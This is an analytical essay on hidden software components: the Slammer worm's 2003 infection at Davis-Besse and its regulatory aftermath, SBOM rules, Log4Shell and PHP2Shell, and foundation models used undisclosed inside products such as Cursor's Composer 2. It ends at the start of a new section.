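The NRC identified two main causes. The first was the external line behind the firewall. An NRC security order in February 2002 had alerted plant operators to such connections, but FirstEnergy's IT staff had dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers what they had done. The second was that those engineers did not know about the patch.

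#### Whether the engine was hidden

The NRC did not describe Davis-Besse as a case of a hidden engine, though it might look like one because it involved an outside supplier's application and engineers who missed a warning. The NRC named SQL Server 2000 throughout and never mentioned MSDE. It said that the engineers were unaware of the patch, but not that they were unaware of running SQL Server.

Engineers who knew about the engine but did not follow Microsoft's bulletins would have missed the patch too. The NRC also left open whether the consultant had installed the infected database, or whether the consultant's application used it. The case is weak evidence about bundled software, though it is good evidence about connections that bypass a firewall and about staff who do not share information.

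FirstEnergy made five changes afterwards:

- It required its network staff to document every external connection to the internal network.
- It installed the patch.
- It put a firewall between the corporate network and the plant's network.
- It required monitoring and filtering of data entering the plant, to the same standard as at the corporate firewall.
- It set up a process for its computer engineers to review security patches for the systems they supported and install them within an acceptable time.

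The new firewall could protect even a database engine that nobody knew about from a worm on the corporate network, but the patch reviews could not protect such an engine. The NRC's list does not include an inventory of the components inside the plant's applications.

### The dispute over how serious it was

The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the plant's control and protection functions kept working. It acknowledged, however, that the losses had burdened the operators. The NRC (2003) added in a press release that its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or able only to send data to them. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that an analogue backup for the display also kept working. Matthew Chiramal of the NRC told CBS News that operators used the two failed systems to monitor pressure and temperature during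 accidents, but that the systems did not formally count as safety equipment.

Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, wrote to the NRC on 22 August 2003 and received a reply on 2 October. On 20 October he sent a second letter, calling many of the answers vague, incomplete or contradictory (Markey, 2003).

He was surprised to read that the loss of the two systems did not affect safety. He pointed out that plants had the safety display because monitoring equipment had failed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that the display also sent critical measurements to the NRC's operations centre in real time. He asked why the plant ran these systems at all if monitoring was not necessary for safe operation.

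The NRC had also assured Markey that the plant was "in a safely defueled condition" at the time. He replied that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He asked what would have happened at a running reactor, whether anyone had analysed the worst case, and whether staff could have shut down the infected server without first shutting down the reactor.

The NRC was probably right about what happened in January 2003. The reactor had no fuel in it, and the worm did not reach the systems that controlled or protected the plant. The NRC's rule about isolating safety systems also applied to running reactors, so a similar infection at another plant should not have been able to take over a reactor's controls.

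But Markey was asking about how operators would handle an emergency. They need to know what is happening in the reactor, and losing their main display could lead them to make worse decisions even if every pump and valve still worked. The analogue backup makes this less worrying, but it does not show how well a crew would have coped with an accident while two computer systems were down. The NRC did not analyse that in its public statements.

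#### Whether FirstEnergy had broken any rules

The NRC told Markey that FirstEnergy had not violated its requirements. He asked whether this meant the requirements were inadequate, and whether the NRC would now require firewalls and prompt patching. Chris Wysopal of the security firm AtStake told CBS News that guidelines that permitted these failures "must be totally wrong". The information notice required no action from other plants.

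Markey went further than the evidence when he suggested that FirstEnergy's IT staff had falsely claimed to have fixed the problem with the T1 line. The NRC had written only that the IT staff carried out its order without telling the plant's engineers. It did not report that they knew of the line or say when the consultant had connected it, so the line may not have existed when they carried out the order.

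It is also unclear how closely the NRC had checked. In a letter about Davis-Besse, the NRC wrote that during 2002 it had completed the first phase of inspecting the security measures it had ordered at every commercial nuclear plant. The remaining inspections at Davis-Besse were due to finish in September 2003. If the first phase covered network connections and the line was already there, the inspectors missed it.

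#### Why the warning took seven months

Markey asked why the NRC had taken more than seven months to warn other plants, and whether it would have warned them if he had not written. The notice came out a week after his first letter. However, the technical editor's entry in its sign-off record is dated 19 August, three days before he wrote, so the NRC was already preparing it.

NRC officials explained the delay in different ways. Chiramal said the NRC had heard about the event "through the grapevine", and CBS News reported that FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the worm's effects on its systems. Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, told Poulsen the matter had gone through the usual process and FirstEnergy had handed it over after finishing its investigations. According to Poulsen, the industry had circulated a private advisory in March, and a FirstEnergy official had e-mailed similar information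 to the NRC in April. On that timeline, the NRC knew about the infection for about four months before warning all the other plants.

The published record of the dispute does not include a final reply from the NRC to Markey. The NRC released its file on his second letter, *G20030637/LTR-03-0695* (2003), on 29 December 2003. Its list of official letters from that year, *Commission Correspondence* (2003), contains no answer to him about Slammer. But the list also omits the reply of 2 October, which Markey quoted, so the NRC may well have answered him again.

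The NRC eventually adopted a binding rule, 10 CFR 73.54, which requires every company licensed to operate a nuclear power plant to submit a cybersecurity plan for NRC approval and then carry it out. According to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Cybersecurity Deficient at Davis-Besse*, the regulator later found the plant in violation of its cybersecurity rules and ordered Energy Harbor, which owned it by then, to develop new procedures.

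## What changed afterwards in default settings and software ingredient lists

Within months of Slammer, Microsoft changed MSDE so that it would not accept network connections until someone turned them on. This default can protect even owners who have never heard of MSDE from the next worm. Governments later turned to another remedy, a list of the components inside each product, which helps only if someone acts on it.

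### Keeping the engine off the network

Service Pack 3 gave MSDE's setup program a switch for installing the engine with network connections turned off. Probably few vendors used it, because the default left the connections on and, according to Microsoft, the setup program's help text did not mention the switch.

Service Pack 3a, which Microsoft had issued by April 2003, reversed that default for new copies, keeping port 1434 closed. Applications on the same machine were unaffected because they could send requests through shared memory, which both programs can read and write. Directions on Microsoft's *SQL Server Updated Against Slammer* (2003) reports that Microsoft also added the protection to the product discs, so that new servers would have it from the start.

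Microsoft was more cautious about changing existing copies. If an engine had its network connections on, an upgrade to Service Pack 3a left them on unless the administrator chose otherwise, presumably because some applications needed them. Slammer could not infect the upgraded engine, but an attacker could still reach it over the network and exploit a flaw found later.

SQL Server 2005 Express, the free successor to MSDE, kept the safer default. According to Microsoft's *Default SQL Server Network Configuration*, a new installation of Express did not accept TCP/IP connections, while the Enterprise, Standard and Workgroup editions, which organisations bought to serve other machines, did. The directory on port 1434 became a separate program, SQL Server Browser. It did not start automatically on a new installation of Express, except in a few cases, such as when the machine already had SQL Server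 2000.

These defaults did not protect customers whose vendors kept shipping the old engine, but Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, did. Microsoft's *A message stating that an instance of SQL Server is vulnerable* explains that the update made Windows disable the network ports of any SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000 that lacked the third service pack or an equivalent patch, whether the engine was already on the machine or arrived later inside another product. Windows Server 2003 did the same, according to an entry in EventTracker's catalogue of Windows log messages. The XP update also turned on the Windows firewall by default, so administrators had to add an exception before other machines could reach even a patched engine.

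This protects people who never learn that the component exists, because it doesn't rely on a warning passing from Microsoft to the vendor, then the customer, then whoever maintains the machine. Somebody only has to update Windows, which most people do for other reasons. It also protected some people who had decided not to patch. In September 2004, a forum user complained that his SQL Server had stopped accepting TCP connections after he installed a service pack (Glyn, 2004). He had seen the message that the engine needed patching, but would "rather not install the patch at this moment in time" and asked how to get rid of the message.

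As his complaint also shows, the remedy breaks products that need the network. An office where ten people share one database has to open the port again, and attackers can then reach any flaw behind it. Mell and Tracy (2002), in *Procedures for Handling Security Patches*, had already warned administrators against thinking that a firewall reduced the need for timely patching, since every firewall lets some traffic through.

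### Slammer traffic in later years

Machines that received neither the patch nor the Windows updates stayed exposed. In tests at eWEEK's laboratory around the first anniversary of the outbreak, an unpatched SQL Server caught the worm in less than ten minutes, as Rapoza (2004), in *Locking Down SQL Server 2000*, reported. For a random message to reach one particular address about every ten minutes, all the infected machines together must send

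$$\frac{2^{32}}{600} \approx 7.2 \text{ million}$$

messages a second, or about an eighth of the peak in January 2003. About 1,800 machines could manage that at the average speed measured early in the outbreak. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a small remnant of the original 75,000 was enough to make the internet dangerous for an unpatched engine.

Slammer lasted much longer than that. *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity* (Liston, 2010) announced a month-long clean-up campaign in October 2010, run by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, still ranked the worm among the most common network attacks in early 2011 and spoke of "millions and billions" of packets a day. Traffic on that scale does not require many infected machines. One with a 10-megabit connection can send about 240 million packets a day, so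 four or five could send a billion.

Slammer traffic dropped suddenly on 9 and 10 March 2011. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) mentioned two suggested causes, the earthquake in Japan and Microsoft's monthly patches. The earthquake struck on 11 March, too late to explain the drop. The patches came out on 8 March, which fits the timing, but it seems unlikely that machines left unpatched for eight years would get the fix that week. If a few well-connected machines were sending most of the packets, unplugging them could have caused the drop.

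It is hard to measure how much the new defaults helped, because patches, blocked ports and the retirement of old computers all reduced the number of vulnerable engines over the same years, and nobody counted the bundled copies separately. The main reason to think the defaults helped is that the worm could not infect an engine that did not receive its message.

### What an ingredient list contains

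In August 2002, a month after Microsoft published the patch, Mell and Tracy's guidance for NIST listed an inventory of hardware and software as a patching team's first duty. A company that followed this advice would have listed its payroll and backup programs, but probably not the database engine inside them. Where a vendor had used merge modules to install the engine, even Windows recorded only the vendor's product.

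A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *Wild SBOMs* (2025) traces the main formats to 2009 (SWID tags), 2010 (SPDX) and 2017 (CycloneDX); the last two can now describe AI models as well. In July 2021 the US Department of Commerce set out seven pieces of information that an SBOM should contain at a minimum. For an invented payroll product of 2002, the entry for the database engine might have looked like this:

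| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the component | Microsoft |
| Component name | SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine (MSDE 2000) |
| Version | 8.00.194 |
| Other identifier | microsoft:msde:2000 |
| Relationship | Included in Example Payroll 4.2 |
| Author of the list | Example Software Ltd |
| Date and time | 3 June 2002, 09:00 UTC |

An owner with such lists for all its products could have searched them for "MSDE 2000" on 25 July 2002, the day Microsoft added that name to its bulletin, and found the payroll program at once. A search the day before for "SQL Server 2000", the product named in Microsoft's e-mail, might have missed it. The owner would also have seen from the version number that this copy had no service pack and needed Service Pack 2 before the patch.

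The entry does not show whether the engine was listening on the network or whether the vendor had built a customised copy that Microsoft's download could not repair, both of which the owner needed to know. It also describes the product only as shipped, so a list from June would not have changed if Microsoft's October 2002 hotfix had put the vulnerable file back on a patched machine.

### Who has to provide one

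US requirements for companies that sell software to the government have weakened since they were introduced. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 called for SBOMs and led to the minimum fields. In September 2022 the White House budget office issued a memorandum that required federal agencies to collect written assurances from software makers about how they developed their products, and allowed agencies to ask for an SBOM. President Trump cut back some related plans in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the memorandum, so each agency now decides what evidence it wants and may still require an SBOM in a contract.

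In August 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US organisations on computer security, published a draft revision of the minimum elements for software ingredient lists. It added each component's licence and hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does), the tool that made the list, and the stage at which the tool made it. A fresh list with hashes could have exposed the file that Microsoft's hotfix put back. Under the draft, lists would also include the components of components, at every level.

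Medical devices have a firmer rule. Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a new device that contains software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM. FDA guidance recommends that makers also give this information to users. With an SBOM, a hospital could have checked for itself whether its equipment contained the vulnerable code that the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned about in 2003. But the law does not apply to devices already in use, and hospitals keep equipment for many years.

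The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wide range of products, from routers to accounting software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product, though it only has to include the top-level components. They don't have to give it to customers, but regulators can ask to see it. The act also requires products to have a secure default configuration.

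Its reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also inform the affected users. A 24-hour warning would have come too late for most of Slammer's victims, which were infected within ten minutes, but it would have helped offices prepare for Monday. Such warnings are much more useful against slower attacks, and vendors that bundle other companies' software now have a legal duty to report that no vendor had in 2003.

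### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep a record of what they do. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw, Log4Shell, in how it handled the text it recorded. If the text contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j would look it up on another machine and could run code from there. An attacker only had to get a program to record such a reference, for instance by entering it as a user name.

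Google's Open Source Insights team found 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, or more than 8% of the total. Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly. The rest, about 80%, depended on it through one or more other packages, and in most cases Log4j was at least five levels down. The team later narrowed the count to about 17,000 packages that depended on the part of Log4j containing the flaw.

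MSDE was usually one level down, inside the product the customer had bought, so an SBOM listing only top-level components would have included it. The same kind of list would have included Log4j for only about a fifth of the packages in Google's first count. The share may differ for finished products, since Google counted packages in a public store, but the European rule's minimum of top-level components looks too shallow for flaws like the one in Log4j.

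The depth of the dependency chain also slows the repair, because the maintainers at each level often have to adopt the fixed version from the level below. If each of five levels passes on the fix promptly 80% of the time, it gets through all five promptly only 33% of the time. Within about a week of the disclosure, maintainers had fixed nearly 5,000 of the affected packages.

Searching for affected software also took a lot of time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell. Good ingredient lists would have saved some of those hours, though the figure also includes repairs.

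### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language for websites, including the pages people use to manage cameras, routers and storage devices. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days earlier. PHP's maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

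The operator of a website could install the fix directly. In a device, as Knake (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, explains, PHP is part of the built-in software, so the owner has to wait for the manufacturer. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre kept a public list of products containing PHP. Knake gives the figures for 28 October, a week after the fix:

| Status | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 144 | 19% |
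| Vulnerable | 218 | 29% |
| Still under investigation | 354 | 47% |
| Other | 41 | 5% |
| Total | 757 | 100% |

This is a great improvement on 2003, when an independent consultant had to collect such a list on his own website. But the manufacturers of nearly half the products had still not worked out whether they were vulnerable, much as Cisco had needed over a week to get its Slammer advisory right. An SBOM can show whether a product contains PHP, but somebody who knows the product still has to find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw through it.

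Many owners did not know where they had PHP. Justin Timothy of the security firm GuidePoint said in Alspach (2026), *PHP Threat Is Likely Far From Over, Despite Limited Exploitation So Far*, that his firm was seeing many clients patch, but "equally seeing clients who aren't aware of the services that use PHP". Kwak (곽, 2026), in *기업 내부망 PHP 사용 장비 96% 취약점 노출*, reported figures from the South Korean security company Genians that support him. Of the devices running PHP on the internal networks of Genians customers, 96% were vulnerable, which is not surprising nine days after the fix. It is more worrying that 78% of the vulnerable devices used PHP 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project offers no fix. Only 24% of the devices were conventional servers, and even Genians, whose business is identifying devices, could not identify the type of another 27%, though that business also gives it a reason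 to stress the problem.

The best-documented attacks hit a product with PHP inside it. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by 30 October attackers had taken control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress sites. WordPress, the popular website software, is the use of PHP that most administrators would have thought of first.

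By 22 October it was public that every version of Palo Alto's firewall software was affected, so the firewalls' owners could learn of the danger without an SBOM. Zorz (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*, noted that there was no fix yet. On 26 October the company had fixes for only some versions and planned to release the rest by 30 October, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026). In the meantime, the danger depended on whether the firewall's management page was open to the internet, since The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) describes the attacks as aimed at exposed pages. An owner who had always kept that page on an internal network was much safer, even without knowing that it ran on PHP.

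The flaw potentially affected 22.6 million exposed systems, but the known damage was small. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* that a China-linked group had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and hit 25 servers. Sanabria, a security analyst, thought in the second week that the flaws were very hard to exploit and that devices posed little risk if untrusted networks could not reach them. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The episode is better evidence of how long it takes to find and repair a hidden component than of the harm caused by failing to do so.

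### Whether the lists are accurate, and whether anyone uses them

An SBOM with a missing entry can be worse than none. Kaseya's customers might have found this in 2003 if they had trusted the wrong engine version on the sqlsecurity.com list. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, found that tools for making SBOMs were often immature, incomplete and inconsistent. In one comparison it covers, some tools for JavaScript packages missed a large share of the components.

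*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested six tools on 3,287 real software projects and collected 55,444 software ingredient lists (SBOMs). For some languages, the tools' agreement on which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. New versions of a tool often disagreed with older ones. The tools also got the packages' licences right less than 20% of the time, but according to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), the study checked accuracy on only 100 projects, all in Python. An owner who searched two such lists for the same component could easily get two different answers, and the disagreement alone would not show which was wrong.

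These studies mostly ran tools on public source code. MSDE would have been easy to list, because a vendor that deliberately adds a database engine to its installer knows it is there and could list it correctly by hand. Listing components that arrive through several levels of dependencies, as Log4j did, relies much more on the tools.

There is also little sign that customers read the lists. *Wild SBOMs* cites a 2022 Linux Foundation survey in which 20% of organisations said they produced SBOMs and 40% said they used them. But *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that producing SBOMs was among the security tasks organisations had adopted least, and concluded from its interviews that using them "is not yet happening". Some interviewees seemed to treat them as a formality. The study described SBOMs as becoming mandatory in the United States, but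 the budget office withdrew its memorandum four months later, so the pressure to produce them may since have fallen. Many lists also never reach customers. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a finding that only 46% of projects with SBOM tools published the result.

Critics conclude that a list does nothing unless someone reads it and can patch the software it names. A small office with a payroll program will never read one, but someone else can read it for them. If lists had been available in July 2002, CERT/CC could have searched them for MSDE 2000 and written to the vendors that bundled it six months before the worm, instead of weeks after it. A company that manages computers for small offices could run the same search automatically for all its clients.

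The second half of the objection is harder to answer, because by 28 October 2026 manufacturers had fixed only 144 of the 757 products in the Dutch count. However good its lists were, the owner of an unfixed product could only restrict who could reach the device, disconnect it or wait for a fix.

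## How foundation models come to run unseen inside products

In March 2026, users of the coding tool Cursor learned that its newest AI model, Composer 2, was an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's announcement had not mentioned Kimi, and users found out only because one of them intercepted the program's network traffic. They would have known at once from a list of components. Another company's model can get into a product by several routes, and who knows about it depends on the route.

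### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, a US company, makes Cursor, a program in which developers write software with AI models. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the company presented its Composer 2 model as evidence that it did serious AI research of its own. Within hours, a developer who posts under the name Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each message. One outgoing request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" evidently stood for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Fynn's post, which included the line "At least rename the model ID," got 2.6 million views.

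The discovery was partly luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Neither company disputed the finding. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed it within hours, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). VentureBeat still asked whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. Moonshot was the company with a reason to complain, but it congratulated Cursor, so either the partnership covered attribution or Moonshot valued the publicity more.

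The share of Composer 2 that comes from Kimi is harder to determine. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's research team explained in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), released days after the launch, that it chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on internal tests, including how well they predicted the company's own code. The team then trained the model further, first on data that was mostly code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

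That is a lot of work, and Composer 2 may well behave very differently from Kimi. But Robinson's figure measures the compute used in training, not how much of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi, whose 1.04 trillion parameters Cursor started from.

Cursor has been open about Kimi since then. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's website, Rush thanked the Kimi team and Fireworks. When Cursor introduced the next version, Composer 2.5, it named Kimi K2.5 as the base and announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

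Cursor could confirm that it used Kimi much faster than Cisco could work out which of its own products were affected in 2003, because a company that puts so much work into adapting a model is very unlikely to lose track of which one it used. Unlike the owners of MSDE 2000, Cursor's users had no copy of the model to search for.

### Hosted models and suppliers' suppliers

The simplest way to build a model into a product is to call one hosted by its provider. The product adds its own instructions to whatever the customer typed, sends the text to the provider's machines and displays the reply under its own brand. The vendor knows which model it asked for, but the customer may see only the vendor's name. The provider knows which account sent the request, but not necessarily which product or customer it came from.

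*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of this market. If so, a buyer who guessed that a product used a model from one of the three would usually be right, but the guess would not help much when only one of them had a problem. Kaseya's customers also saw only the vendor's name, but their copy of Microsoft's engine stayed the same until somebody changed it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model overnight.

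There can also be more companies between the customer and the model. Suppose an insurer buys a claims program whose maker bought the summarising feature from another firm. That firm calls a hosted model and knows which one it is. The maker of the claims program knows only if it asked, and the insurer would have to get the answer through both companies. In the earlier invented example, each step of a warning worked 80% of the time, so 51% of owners heard it after three steps. A fourth step would reduce this to 41%.

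Cursor got Kimi, Moonshot's model, through Fireworks. Every company in the chain knew about Kimi, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement, but the people using the product did not. The closest case from the Slammer weekend is Bank One, whose problems probably came from trouble at First Data.

### Open-weight models under new names

A company can also download an open-weight model, fine-tune it (train it further on examples of a particular job), rename it and build it into a product. A company that does this work itself knows where the model came from, but one that starts from somebody else's adapted version has to trust that person's description. The original developer may not know about the product, since anyone can use the published parameters without reporting back.

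Airbnb's customer support is a well-documented case outside software development. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

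Airbnb had not kept this secret. The committees had already written to the company about it in the spring, and MeriTalk wrote that Airbnb reportedly preferred Qwen to US models because of cost and speed. But a guest who wants a refund for a cancelled booking is unlikely to have read about it, so a company's use of a model can be public knowledge in the industry and still be unknown to most people who talk to the model.

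The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The count includes only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, so the full number may be higher. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

The committees' chairmen want a national effort to build competing American models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The facts about the companies are more reliable because they come largely from the companies' own documents and answers. They do not show how common the practice is, since the committees picked three firms as illustrations. They also do not show wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

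This route most closely resembles the spread of the royalty-free MSDE 2000. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so there was no sale to count. Market shares based on spending will therefore miss much of the use of open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that Chinese open models seem to be overtaking American ones in how widely others build on them, but that adoption is inherently hard to measure.

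Vendors mostly shipped MSDE 2000 unmodified, and each copy still reported Microsoft's build number. A company that fine-tunes a model, by contrast, changes its parameters and can give it any name.

#### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, can state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these statements in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models across five generations.

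They found that adapted models tend to have less documentation than the models they were adapted from. A model's main documentation is its model card, which describes how the model works and what it is for. When both the original "parent" model and its adapted "child" had a card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of the adapted models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

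Licences also differed between parent and child models in 15% of some 320,000 links. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include a copy of Gemma's terms, but Apache 2.0 and MIT do not. A company that checked only the adapted model's licence could therefore miss conditions attached to its ancestor.

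The trees rely on uploaders to declare each model's parent. A model with no declared parent looks like the start of a new family, so the models probably share more ancestry than the trees show. The study cited earlier traced 98,436 models to 161 base models, an average of about 600 descendants per base. Neither study shows which of these models ended up in a product that somebody bought, and many surely did not.

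Ecosystem Graphs, a 2023 project, was an early attempt at a wider map. According to Laufer and colleagues, it treated AI development as a network of dependencies and analysed a preliminary set of 128 models. Two years later, Laufer's group counted more than 14,000 times as many, far too many to map by hand.

### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training a second model to give similar answers. This copies none of the first model's parameters, so there is no shared file to look for. The developer of the second model knows what it did, but the company whose model supplied the answers may see only accounts that ask an unusual number of questions, and buyers of the second model see no sign of the first.

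Cursor may also be an example of this route. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (April 2026) described Moonshot as one of the Chinese companies publicly implicated in large-scale distillation of American models. If Moonshot used data distilled from American models for Kimi K2.5, some of what an American model had learned went into a Chinese model and then back into an American product. But the announcement concerned Moonshot's conduct in general and does not establish which data went into Kimi K2.5.

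A product whose model was trained on another model's answers would keep working if the original provider closed down, so it does not depend on the original model the way an Airbnb assistant depends on Qwen. Its model may still pick up some of the original's faults. MSDE 2000 is not a good comparison here, because Slammer needed Microsoft's actual code and would not have infected a rival engine that gave the same answers to the same queries.

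### Routers and updates

Some products use more than one model, and a program called a router chooses one for each request. It might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or use a second provider when the first is unavailable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that most application developers keep a second provider ready, so many products can probably switch providers even if they seldom do.

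With a router, the vendor knows which models are possible, but may have to consult its logs to find out which one gave a particular answer. If another company runs the router, the vendor may not have the logs. Customers can easily get the wrong impression from trying the product. If a router sends 5% of requests to a certain model, a customer who makes 20 trial requests has a

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

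or 36%, chance of never getting an answer from it. MSDE 2000 was simpler in this respect, because an application did not switch between Microsoft's engine and somebody else's from one request to the next.

A model can also arrive in an update to software the customer already owns. Tunguz notes that Cursor launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users. A company that had reviewed and approved Cursor in February would have had to review it again in March, and the announcement gave it no reason to ask about Kimi.

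MSDE 2000 reached McReynolds's company in a similar way, with two days' notice. When the product runs on the vendor's machines, the customer may get even less notice, because there may be no installation to prepare for.

### What model developers disclose

Buyers might try asking a model's developer where the model is in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. One question was whether the developer named the models from which its own was derived, including any used for distillation. Another was whether it named the five main outside products or services that used the model.

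The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It may have fallen partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. But how models were used after release was among the topics developers disclosed least about. The same gap appeared in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), where developers of open models gave limited information about the applications built on them and other developers gave none.

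A low score can mean that a developer withholds what it knows or that it doesn't know. The provider of a hosted model has billing records, so it could name its largest customers, though not always the customers they serve. The developer of an open-weight model may know little more than how many people downloaded it. Among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. Moonshot was not among the 13.

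### Why vendors keep quiet, and whether buyers need to know

Sanger admitted the omission of Kimi, but most explanations for it came from other people. VentureBeat suggested two reasons. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion as a company that did its own AI research, and relying on someone else's model made it look less impressive. Kimi was also Chinese, and many government and business customers had begun to care where models came from.

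Vendors have other commercial reasons for not naming the model, though nobody in these cases gave them. A customer who knows which model a product uses can look up what it costs and ask what the rest of the price is for, or go directly to the provider. Once a vendor has named its model, it also has to explain any switch to another. Being able to switch quietly gives it more bargaining power with its suppliers.

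Some executives speak openly despite these reasons. A news report extracted on Slashdot described Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI start-up Lindy publicly promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Low costs appeal to investors, so one company may want to advertise a fact that another leaves out of an announcement.

Vendors can argue that their customers are buying a function and don't need to know its parts. Someone who buys a payroll program wants the wages to be right and does not care which database stores them. The vendor chooses the components, tests them together and is responsible for the result. Naming the base model could also mislead customers, since building Composer 2 from Kimi took three times as much computing as building Kimi itself, and the name may be out of date within months.

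This is a reasonable argument about anything customers can judge by using the product. If Composer 2 writes bad code, a programmer will notice without having heard of Kimi. The argument is much weaker for things that don't show in ordinary use. A payroll program with an unpatched copy of MSDE 2000 could calculate everyone's wages correctly while still being vulnerable to the worm.

Vendors, too, sometimes treat a model's identity as important. Faisal reported that Anysphere told the House committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If a model's origin is reason enough for a vendor to consider replacing it, customers can fairly say that it matters to them too.

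A vendor could tell its customers in confidence which model its product uses. This would protect its public image but not its bargaining position. In November 2026 US politicians were considering firmer measures. The House committees recommended an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), and the Trump administration was weighing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). A rule limited to Chinese models would have covered Composer 2, but it would not help a hospital that buys two products so that one can stand in for the other, without knowing that both call the same American model.

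## Which flaws a hidden model passes on, and who can repair them

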